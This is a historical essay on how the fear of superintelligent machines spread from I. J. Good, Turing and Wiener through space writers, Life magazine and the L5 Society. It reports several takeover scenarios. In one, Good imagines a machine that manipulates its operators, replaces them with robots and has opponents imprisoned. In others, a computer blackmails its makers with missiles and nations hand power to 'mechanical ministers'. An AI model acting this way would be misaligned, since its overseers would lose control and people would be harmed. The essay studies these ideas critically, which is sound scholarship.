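# How space advocates, futurists and the counterculture carried the worry about superintelligent machines, 1965–2000

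## What was the worry about superintelligent machines, and who had stated it by 1965?

A superintelligence is any intellect well beyond the best human minds. The worry is that people could build a superintelligent machine, lose control of it, and be displaced or wiped out. Universities and dedicated institutes now study this danger, but between the 1960s and the 1990s most of the people who kept the idea going were space enthusiasts, futurists, science writers and readers of small magazines, many of them in California.

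The British statistician I. J. Good, who had served in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the worry about superintelligent machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in nearly the form people still quote. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine before the century ended. By 1970 he was suggesting, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, that people start an association to deal with the dangers. No institute for the problem existed until 2000, when the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history by Burden and colleagues (2023).

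Good wrote in 1982 that "the urgent drives out the important," a line quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. That may well explain why busy computer scientists left the worry alone for thirty-five years, but it does not explain why people who wanted to live in orbit took it up.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good wrote the paper while he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory. It grew out of talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of American engineers the following January. The famous argument takes up one short paragraph near the start, and most of the paper is about how groups of neurons might store and recall meaning.

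It begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." The word "all" makes this a strict standard, since a machine that outperformed every living mathematician but could not follow a joke would not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later loosened it. Burden and colleagues quote him as describing a "superintelligence" as much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", and he deliberately left open what sort of thing it might be. Both men assume that minds can be ranked across very different activities and that one can be judged far ahead of the others.

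Good knew that defining an ultraintelligent machine did not show that anyone could build one, and he answered a skeptic on the point. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted the economic argument. But if engineers could reach ordinary human intelligence at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure. The guess matters because the explosion in his paragraph starts from a machine already far more intelligent than any person, and he relied on the guess to get from human-level intelligence to that machine.

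Good's next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. This is the tightest part of the argument, though Good had to treat design as something that happens in a mind. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that people would find the right design for the first machine by "the usual scientific method of successive approximation", which includes experiments. Experiments need equipment, money and time, and a cleverer designer can use less of these but still needs some.

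Good concluded from the design premise that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the fact that each machine can design a better one does not settle how much better, or how quickly. If every machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, capability grows more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, the machines improve forever but never get more than about 21 percent beyond the first. Good's premise fits both cases, but only the first is an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky starts from the same paragraph and asks the question Good skipped, which is how fast a mind's intelligence grows when it reinvests that intelligence in itself.

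Good did address a different gap, the possibility that a machine could improve on itself but would decline to. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, "out of all recognition", by acquiring new equipment. His argument therefore did not require machines to be selfless, but it still assumed, without support, that they would want to improve in some form.

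Good then wrote his best-known phrase. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make," on one condition, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This condition is stranger than people tend to notice, because Good expected to get the method of control from the machine instead of having engineers work it out beforehand. That helps only if the machine is already trustworthy when it gives the advice. The same must hold for its descendants, and Good had written a page earlier that ultraintelligent machines would design them all, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

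No section of the paper is about control. In the conclusions, Good repeated the claim about the last invention but left out the proviso.

Good's paper is mainly a case for building an ultraintelligent machine, and it raises the worry in the course of making that case. It opens by declaring that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. An economist named Carter had estimated the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10<sup>17</sup> pounds. He added that "the sign is uncertain". The same machine that gave people a good chance of surviving indefinitely might make them "redundant". Good called such matters "very real and urgent".

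He thought the machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network and handle ordinary language with ease. Its makers would teach it like a child, by reward and punishment, without first having to solve every problem about meaning. Until it arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership. Later writers call this approach intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through computers, networks or interfaces instead of building a separate machine mind.

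### The statements before 1965

Burden and colleagues credit the 1965 paper with the first statement of the intelligence explosion, but Good's own footnotes cite earlier work, including a book review he published in 1951, a report of 1959 and an essay of 1962. The report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, came from a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, when he worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. Its main subject was the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, but Good also defined learning as the improvement of a procedure in the light of experience. He then defined a further type of learning, which improves the procedure for improving procedures, "and so on", and so came close to the idea of a machine that improves its own ability to improve.

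Later in the lecture, Good said outright that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one. He expected an "explosion" at that point, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and nobody would need to work. The outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings." This is blunter than the 1965 version, and I think most readers would find it better on control, because designers have to supply an aim, while the 1965 version leaves them hoping that the machine will be docile.

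Alan Turing had talked about machines taking over on British radio eight years before that report. He gave his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC program made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) includes those words in its timeline of early ideas. Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes another passage from 1951, in which Turing considered the obvious remedy of "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even if that worked, he said, we should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled." Part of what troubled him was the loss of humanity's standing, apart from any loss of life.

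In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people, if they were faster and could learn. He cited a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. Designers of such programs, he argued, lose their understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. If the machine also acts faster than people can follow, they may not know that they should switch it off until it is too late.

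In Wiener's account, the harm comes from a badly stated goal. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and a machine trained on war games that wins "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. He also retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

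Wiener and Good disagreed about whether a highly intelligent machine could be fully obedient. Wiener, thinking of a clever Greek slave with a less intelligent Roman master, wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Five years later, Good made human safety depend on a machine that was both ultraintelligent and docile, and he did not answer this objection.

Samuel Butler, whom Wiener named, had predicted in 1863 that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann observed that above a certain level of complexity automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive", though he drew no warning from this in the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. By 1960 scientists had publicly stated each main part of the worry: the runaway, the loss of control and the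 badly chosen goal. The worry began in respectable places rather than on the fringe. Turing taught at Manchester, Wiener was writing in one of the most widely read journals in science, and Good was lecturing at IBM. But it lacked academic uptake, meaning that university researchers did not yet treat the subject as their own, with papers, posts and institutes.

### How to tell influence from resemblance

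Muehlhauser wrote that such ideas developed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind" over many decades. That may be true, but the dates of these texts can't show it, because two people can reach the same thought separately, especially when both are thinking about the same new machines.

Good certainly knew Turing and had been in touch with Wiener, but these contacts don't show that he got the worry from either of them. The reference list of his 1965 paper has more than a hundred items and includes neither man. Still, it would be surprising if he and Turing had never discussed machines that outthink people. Good also credited a 1946 remark about computers to the mathematician Max Newman, a regular on the panel of *The '51 Society*. He mentioned in the 1959 report that Wiener had told him something about the origins of a theory of neurons.

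Four kinds of evidence can show that an idea passed from one person to another:

- **Citation.** Vernor Vinge, who gave the name "technological singularity" to the point where greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable, quoted Good's paragraph with a reference in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).
- **Reprinting.** In 1999 Robert J. Bradbury put Good's paper on the web, with his own queries about doubtful spellings and a missing superscript still in the text. Virginia Tech reissued a few pages of Good's paper as a technical report in 2005.
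- **Shared membership.** Two people belonged to the same group while its members were discussing the worry. Merely having been colleagues is not enough, which is why the wartime link between Good and Turing does not settle the matter.
- **Testimony.** Someone says where they met the idea. This is often the only evidence for conversations, and it gets less reliable as the years pass.

This report calls a publication, group or meeting a carrier if evidence shows that it passed the worry on to people who later acted on it. Resemblance alone does not count. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor to Less Wrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, remarked on the "strong overlap" between Wiener's article and the forum's own themes. The overlap is real, but the contributor noticed it after the themes were already familiar on the forum,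 so the remark is not evidence that they came from Wiener. This test will miss some real influence because people seldom cite the magazine in which they first met an idea, so a missing citation does not disprove a link.

The first possible carrier of the worry was the British magazine *Spaceflight*, which had an article by Good in press in the year of his paper. A handful of books and journals kept the idea in print over the next decade. Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, started *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1974. In 1975 admirers of the physicist Gerard O'Neill founded the L5 Society to promote his space colonies, large structures where people would live permanently. A 1980 NASA study looked at factories that could copy themselves, and in the early 1980s science magazines wrote about superhuman machines for a mass readership. By the mid-1980s a circle had formed around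 Eric Drexler, who proposed using molecular machines to build things atom by atom. The Extropians, mostly libertarian Californians who wanted to use technology to go beyond human limits, launched their magazine in 1988 and their mailing list in 1991. Vinge presented his paper at a NASA symposium in 1993, and Yudkowsky founded his institute seven years later.

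## Who kept the idea in print in the decade after 1965?

### Good's proposal of 1970

Good returned to the ultraintelligent machine in 1970, in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. *Some future social repercussions of computers* is mostly a survey of past and future computing. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five still to come, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" that relied on computerized cooperation between countries. Alongside these predictions, he called for an association to study the ultraintelligent machine.

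Good argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad," that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980. That date fits his own forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, found that in 1962 Good had guessed 1978 for the explosion, and that by 1970 he had changed his estimate for the machine to "c. 1994 ± 10". That range begins in 1984, so he wanted the discussion finished four years before the earliest date he thought plausible.

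In the paper, Good also answered people who thought they could simply switch the machine off. Muehlhauser reproduced the answer at length in his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators. It suggests paying them well and picks older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early steps need no force, since each is advice that a sensible manager might take. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "just as we should with politicians." This went further than in 1965, when he had only hoped for a docile machine. But he did not say how anyone would inspect a machine's motivation, or why this machine would want to stay switched on.

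He then asked, surprisingly for someone calling for safeguards, whether human extinction would be so bad. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, a world of machines without people would be a "zombie world" with a utility of zero. He thought this preferable to the many human societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he gave those a negative utility. But Good was comparing the zombie world only with some of the worst societies in history, and the more natural comparison is with whatever future people would otherwise have had.

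Nobody seems to have started the association. The 1980 deadline passed, and in 1982 Good wrote that one approach "that cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy, including those an ethical machine would depend on. He was again relying on the machine to provide the safeguards. Publishing the proposal in a new journal of environmental studies can't have helped, since few people who worked on computers would have read it. When Muehlhauser drew attention to the proposal again in 2012, he was running the Singularity Institute, which was roughly the kind of organization Good had asked for, but its founders had come up with the idea without his 1970 paper. The paper therefore did not spread the idea in this period, although it is probably the best thing anyone wrote on the subject in that decade.

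### The space writers

Writers on spaceflight came to superhuman machines through thinking about alien civilizations. Imagining a civilization a million years older than ours soon raises the question of what its computers have become. *Intelligence in the universe* (MacGowan and Ordway, 1966), a survey published by Prentice-Hall, treats thinking machines as part of that subject. It asserts that a general-purpose digital computer can think "in every sense of the word," provided that the questioner defines thinking exactly.

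In his timeline, Muehlhauser quotes a more worrying argument from the same year and credits it to C. Maxwell Cade, a British author who wrote about life on other worlds. In this argument, governments slowly realize that they can build machines with superhuman thinking ability through a major national effort. A nation that has made that effort will want a return on it, so it will use the machine to decide national policy. Restricting the information the machine receives makes its advice worse, but without restrictions the government has in effect surrendered control of the country "to the judgment of the robot." Any nation led by such an intelligence would rise quickly to world domination, so somebody is certain to build one. Other countries must then accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or be dominated by those that have them, and the process ends in a single authority over the whole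 Earth.

This argument doesn't require a machine that wants power, or even an intelligence explosion. People give up control one reasonable decision at a time because they are afraid of other people. The argument therefore differs from Good's, and would not be refuted if Good were wrong about runaway self-improvement. Its weakest step is the last, that one nation must win. The passage gives no reason for this, and two nations with equally good mechanical ministers might hold each other in check for a long time, as two nations with nuclear weapons were doing in 1966. The passage also moves quickly from advice to control, though a government can give an adviser full information and still overrule it.

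The passage is good evidence that someone in this literature was making the rivalry argument by 1966, but weaker evidence that it was Cade. *AI Risk & Opportunity* has no entry for Cade in its list of references, and MacGowan and Ordway wrote on the same subject in the same year, so it would be easy to confuse the two books.

Two years later the idea reached a far larger readership in Playboy. In *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted MacGowan and Ordway on thinking computers, followed by Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, and Good. Clarke had chaired the British Interplanetary Society, which publishes *Spaceflight*, the magazine Good had written for. He told readers to expect "a kind of chain reaction" in which machines improve themselves and each computer generation might last only a few months. He also quoted Good's remark that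 building an ultraintelligent machine is playing with fire, and that fire had helped keep the other animals at bay. Clarke added that when the machine arrives, "we may be the 'other animals'".

Clarke cited Good, so the idea certainly passed from one to the other. He repeated Good's line about the last invention that man need make, but left out the condition that the machine be docile. Most of the essay is about what people will do with their time. He thought a world run by machines might have room for about 1,000,000 people, living as nomads in a restored wilderness, while the machines pursued their own affairs in the deep sea or in orbit. "There will be no areas of conflict," he wrote, and his main example was the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society that they have partly rejected. But the Amish prosper because the larger society leaves them alone. Clarke's prediction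 depends on the machines being equally tolerant, and he gave no reason to expect that.

Clarke's connection to these people went beyond reading their work. Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke co-wrote, came out in the same year, with Ordway as its technical adviser and Good as an adviser on computers. In the novel of the film, Clarke credited a future breakthrough in neural networks to "Minsky and Good". Minsky recalled in a recorded interview that he had drawn a pair of mechanical hands for Kubrick on the back of an envelope, and that those in the film were exactly the same. He also said that Clarke had stayed at his house for a few days. So by 1968 a statistician, an AI researcher, a rocket expert and a novelist had all contributed to one film about a computer that kills its crew. They were the closest thing to a shared group in the 1960s, though what they told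 each other about real machines is unknown.

The idea still appeared in space writing a decade later. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, used the phrase "intelligence explosion" and attributed it to "some writers". He guessed roughly that machines evolve 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than living things when biological designers are in charge, and 1 to 10 million times faster once an artificial intellect takes over. To support the second figure, he noted that computer memory had grown about ten-billionfold in a century, while similar growth in brain capacity took a billion years. But human engineers were in charge for that whole century, with computers as their tools, so the growth in memory is evidence about his first case and very weak evidence about how fast a machine would improve on its own. Freitas also quoted James Wesley's prediction that machines "will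 make carbon-based life extinct." Soon afterwards, Freitas worked on NASA's study of self-replicating factories.

### Three stories from 1966

The Swedish plasma physicist Hannes Alfvén (1966), in *The Tale of the Big Computer*, wrote a history of the world as told long after computers had taken charge. He used the pen name Olof Johannesson, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics four years later. The tale goes back to the origins of life and of man, because its narrator regards both as preparation for the computer. Alfvén was making fun of the idea that evolution has been leading up to us. He also described a takeover in which computers govern wisely and people are mostly content, which is harder to object to than a violent one. An English-language edition came out under the blunter title *The End of Man?*, and Vinge listed it in the references of his 1993 paper.

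D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, is a story of massacre, or at least of blackmail. The United States hands its nuclear defense to a computer, the Soviet Union turns out to have done the same, and the two machines demand a line between them. When their makers try to cut it, the machines use their missiles to force them to give in. Muehlhauser wrote in the timeline that Cade "argued the same thing" in the same year, and both start from a rivalry between states, but they differ in how the humans lose. Jones's governments believe they have acquired a weapon and find that it will not take orders, while the governments in the passage credited to Cade know they are handing over power. No citation or testimony connects the two writers, and in 1966, four years after the Cuban missile crisis, each could have thought of the idea independently.

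Vernor Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", a story about intelligence amplification, appeared in the March 1966 issue of the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Its hero is a chimpanzee made far more intelligent by a direct link to a computer. Vinge later recalled that he proposed a sequel in which a human got the same treatment, and that the editor, John W. Campbell, told him that no one, Vinge included, could write such a story. Vinge traced his idea of the singularity partly to that exchange, since an author who cannot write a character much cleverer than himself also cannot foresee what would happen after one arrived. He gave this account years afterwards, but because he went on to spread the idea, *Analog* has a better claim to have helped keep it alive than *Playboy*, which had millions of readers.

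### What *Life* did with a warning

On November 20, 1970, *Life* magazine ran a story about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block and push it off a platform. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald", but it gave general readers one of the fullest accounts yet published of the worry about superintelligent machines.

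According to Darrach, AI experts expected governments to hand economic planning, and perhaps military strategy, to computers for speed and efficiency. Engineers could program such a computer to test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could also write one that overrode the test. This would take only "computer creativity overcoming external restraints," not malice. A machine that can program will soon lead to one that can design a better machine, and Minsky feared that "the spiral could get out of control." When asked about pulling the plug, he answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defense is like cutting off its food supply. He added that the Russians were only three years behind, which repeats the rivalry argument, this time as a reason nobody would dare to switch the system off.

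People remembered other lines from Darrach's article. He also quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that this was a little hopeful and estimated 15 years instead. On control, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," which the editors turned into a headline.

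Minsky denied the forecast as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Decades later he still called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser collected the other complaints from histories of the field. Bert Raphael, one of Shakey's builders, said that the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers throughout his visit. Yet the article opens with Darrach hurrying down a corridor behind the robot. Darrach also claimed that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Shakey at the time "could barely negotiate straight corridors!"

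The article's forecast and its warning need separate treatment. The forecast doesn't fit Minsky's own writing. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass us "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". Both predictions were bold, but neither was close to three years. The warning fits his writing rather well. In the passage that Clarke had quoted in *Playboy* two years before, Minsky called it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", and he left open whether we could keep control of them. So he very likely held the worry that *Life* printed, but not the timetable. It is unclear which of the other quotations he denied, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

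Minsky could be hard to quote. Recalling a 1993 visit to MIT in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) writes that a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate wanted Horgan to ask whether Minsky meant a remark, and to leave it out unless Minsky said it three times.

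*Life* had printed the pets line as a fear about losing control. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from around 2000, treats it as a joke about a missed deadline and as proof of how cocky the early researchers had been. The essay dates the line to 1967 and quotes it as "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets," but gives no source.

### Why AI researchers left it alone

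Clarke wrote in 1968 that very few studies of computers and society had faced Minsky's question about control, because the people involved barely had time to think about the present and because existing computers were so plainly stupid. It was hard to see a machine as humanity's successor when it sent out legal threats over a debt of $0.00. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had reasoned similarly in 1963. Judging by the IQ of the machines he knew, he said, a machine takeover was "a long way in the future" and might never happen.

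Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because many in the field did not think the machines were far off. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, 27 percent said computers would reach adult human level within 20 years and another 32 percent said within 50, according to Muehlhauser. A 30-year-old who agreed with the majority that it would happen within 50 years had good reason to wonder what would come next. In March of the same year, *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence* (Conant, 1972), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed that people might build a high-level artificial intelligence within the next few decades.

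Historians often point to funding cuts instead. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a 1966 advisory report found that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine. Around 1973 the Pentagon's research agency, which was paying for much of American AI, cut its support. That same year the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report so discouraging that the British government ended AI funding at all but two universities. Researchers who had just lost their grants for promising too much had an obvious reason not to talk about machines that would rule the world.

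The funding cuts explain at most part of this neglect, because the worst of them came eight years after Good's paper. AI had plenty of money and confidence during those years, yet nobody pursued his idea. Funding also recovered after the cuts. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", with government and industry paying for useful applications. But the cuts did change the sort of work that a sensible person proposed. Researchers turned to vision, robot movement and expert systems, which are programs that reproduce a specialist's judgment in one narrow area such as medical diagnosis. Someone building a program to diagnose infections had no professional reason to think about ultraintelligence.

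Reputation probably mattered as much as money, and for longer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1965 that the field's methods would never produce intelligent machines, and in public AI researchers were busy defending the claim that their machines could work at all. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery." Researchers had seen in *Life* what happened when one of them talked to a journalist about machines taking over. Even Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who turned against his own field in 1976, was mainly concerned with which decisions people should never give to computers.

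In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz, an aerospace engineer in Ottawa, wrote that human survival might depend on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine might take over and make the human race "redundant". The wording is so close to Good's that Lukasiewicz must have taken it from him, directly or at second hand. Lukasiewicz called the urge to speculate about such a machine "irresistible", but thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict what it would do. For university researchers, this was almost a reason not to start work on the subject, because it is hard to write a grant application about something nobody can predict. Good had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty four years earlier, when he called for an association.

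## How did the space-colony movement become a meeting place for people who thought about machine intelligence?

O'Neill, who taught at Princeton, published his plan for space colonies in 1974, the same year as Lukasiewicz's article. The plan had nothing to do with thinking machines, but it attracted several people who later wrote about them and a few who were already trying to build them.

### O'Neill's plan and its first backers

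In *California Dreamin'*, an essay on technological enthusiasts, the historian W. Patrick McCray traces the plan to a 1969 seminar. O'Neill asked his best students whether the surface of a planet was the right place for a growing technological civilization. He came to think it was not, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet takes a great deal of energy, and he proposed building in open space instead.

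In a statement for a congressional committee, reprinted in *L5 News* (1975), O'Neill described a first colony that would house 10,000 workers and rotate slowly to imitate gravity. An automated launcher on the Moon would supply nearly all the building material. The colonists would pay their way by making satellites that collect sunlight and beam the energy to Earth as microwaves. O'Neill said that none of this needed a rocket more advanced than the space shuttle "and a simple derivative of it", and that construction could start as early as 1981. He put the price at about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for Apollo. McCray notes that this rested on several optimistic assumptions. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, liked the idea but spoke of $100 billion and thought taxpayers would have little desire for it.

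The space-colony movement got its first money from the counterculture. In May 1974 O'Neill held a small meeting at Princeton with seed funding from the Point Foundation, which Stewart Brand had started. The *New York Times* reported the meeting on its front page. *Physics Today* published O'Neill's article that September, and the next summer Stanford and NASA's Ames Research Center hosted O'Neill and about thirty others for a longer study.

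Brand was not yet a convert to space colonies when his foundation paid for the meeting. According to McCray, the meeting got him interested. He then opened his magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, to the subject, and its readers fought about it for years. Some saw a colony as the next step after the rural commune, or as a chance to try out new societies with nobody in charge. Readers who believed that small is beautiful were horrified, and many leaders of the counterculture, including friends of Brand's, condemned the idea. Brand divided his readers into "the ired" and "the inspired". He tried to look neutral in print, but after seeing the first space shuttle he wrote in his diary, "get with the program or stick to your spinning wheel."

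Some of the criticism was about power. A contributor to *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1976) warned that the shuttle would let people build very large antennas in orbit, which would sharpen the view of Earth from space by several orders of magnitude and raise moral problems that the space program might not be equipped to handle. This worry about surveillance was reasonable, but none of the objections McCray reports concerned intelligent machines.

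### The L5 Society

Keith Henson, an electrical engineer, and Carolyn Henson, the daughter of two astronomers, ran a small electronics firm in Tucson, Arizona. They read O'Neill's article, wrote to him, and gave a paper on space farming at his 1975 conference after another speaker dropped out. That August they incorporated the L5 Society, named after a point on the Moon's orbit where a colony would keep its position relative to the Earth and Moon. The society's declared goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony.

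*Reaching for the High Frontier*, Michaud's (1986) history of the pro-space groups, describes the L5 Society as running on volunteers and borrowed equipment. It had 126 members at the end of November 1975. In 1976 Keith Henson spoke to about 1,500 people at a science fiction convention in Kansas City, and the novelist Jerry Pournelle said L5 became a viable organization with that meeting. By 1978 the society had about 3,000 members, who paid $20 a year, or $10 if they were students. In 1984 it had about 9,500 members, more than 70 chapters and a budget of roughly a third of a million dollars.

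McCray says that L5 never had more than about 5,000 members. His figure fits the society's first six or seven years, but Michaud's total is better for 1984 because he was writing just after that year and had interviewed the society's officers. Michaud also explains that the growth came from a mail campaign aimed at science fiction readers. According to McCray, more than two-thirds of members were under thirty-five, most were single men, and about 70 percent had college degrees. Michaud reports that surveys also found an unusually high share of libertarians.

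O'Neill kept his distance, and in 1984 he was still calling the Hensons "those people in Arizona". The Hensons had reason to feel besieged too. Carolyn Henson recalled that strangers turned up at the office with everything they owned, and that she had to tell one of them she could not turn his pool table into a starship.

The society's best-known fight was over the Moon Treaty, a draft United Nations agreement on the use of the Moon and other celestial bodies. L5's leaders feared that its rules on natural resources would scare off investors and delay settlement. In August 1979 Carolyn Henson called Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lobbyist who was already fighting similar rules for seabed mining. He told her that about $100,000 would defeat the treaty, and it took less. Ratiner briefed a group of young members, including Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, who then briefed congressional staff.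 In November two senior senators urged the Secretary of State not to sign, and the State Department shelved the matter.

The United States had never signed the treaty, so the Senate had nothing to vote down. Citizendium's online encyclopedia article *L5 Society* is therefore wrong to say that the Senate defeated it in 1980. Michaud also doubts that L5 deserves much of the credit, because the members of Congress who opposed the treaty mostly cared about the seabed. One veteran of the movement told him that L5 was "the tail on a very large dog." Even so, Drexler and Peterson had taken part in a fight over the rules for an industry that did not exist yet, years before they founded an organization to prepare for another such industry.

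L5 lost its next campaign. In 1980 the government's budget left out $5.5 million for further studies of solar power satellites, which were supposed to pay for the colonies. Hundreds of volunteers telephoned and wrote to Washington, but a House subcommittee rejected the funding, and after that L5's literature mentioned colonies less and less.

L5 merged with the National Space Institute, a larger and more conventional group, to form the National Space Society, and the merger was completed in April 1987. Citizendium gives both 1986 and April 1987 as the date, but the National Space Society's *L5 News*, a guide to the back issues, dates the merger to 1987 and the end of the newsletter to that April.

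### Limits, and the answer to them

Opposition to *The Limits to Growth* largely united these people. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, politicians and scientists, had published it in 1972, using computer simulations to argue that industrial growth could not continue. According to *The Conquest of the Future*, Reason's review of McCray's later book on the movement, O'Neill thought that such talk led toward totalitarianism. He answered that if the Earth is too small for growth, engineering can let people get energy and materials elsewhere.

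In a statement that L5 News printed in 1975, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who later chaired L5's board, wrote that philosophers had once dismissed his generation's belief in progress as "naive optimism", and that "naive pessimism" was now in fashion. By this he meant predicting disaster from new technology after only a superficial look at what inventive people might do about it. The phrase was useful against the Club of Rome. It may also have made it harder to raise worries about machines at L5, since anyone who warned that a technology could end badly risked sounding like an opponent.

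Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" for disputes about technology, in which experts would argue over the disputed facts before neutral scientists. Drexler interviewed him about it for *Space Settlement*, a 1977 special issue of the newsletter L5 News.

McCray says these enthusiasts asked of a technology, "Is it possible?", and seldom asked whether it was needed or would pay. O'Neill did work on costs, but he too argued from possibility. He showed that no law of physics forbade a colony, then that engineers already understood each part, and concluded that a program could begin soon. The first two steps were mostly sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because a project can be possible in every part and still be too expensive or need more cooperation than anyone can arrange. According to Citizendium, transport cost about 10,000 times too much for individuals to pay their own way, as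 the settlers of Plymouth and Utah had.

Robert Freitag, a NASA official, argued in *L5 News* (1977) that a space colony would depend on close cooperation. A person in O'Neill's largest colony would have about one hundred-thousandth as much oxygen as a person on Earth, he said, so mistakes that the Earth's atmosphere absorbs would be fatal there. He thought Apollo had worked because one man was in charge of a chain of command of 400,000 people. A colony would need the same discipline from people who were trying to live their lives, and it would have "to be a dictatorship to start out with." He did not expect large-scale settlement within fifty to a hundred years, and nearly fifty years later there has been none. He also expected motels on the Moon early in the twenty-first century, but none have been built.

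Some of the reasoning in the newsletter was less careful than O'Neill's. In the same issue Duncan Lunan answered a critic who had cited a Hopi prophecy that people would live in the sky before a great disaster. Lunan concluded that the colonies should be built whether or not the prophecy was true, and he should have been suspicious of an argument that gave the same answer in every case. If the prophecy was true and unavoidable, he wrote, colonies were coming anyway and might save some people. If the disaster was avoidable, the colonies were not its cause and nobody needed to cancel them. If the prophecy was false, nothing stood in the way of building them.

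### Leary's three goals

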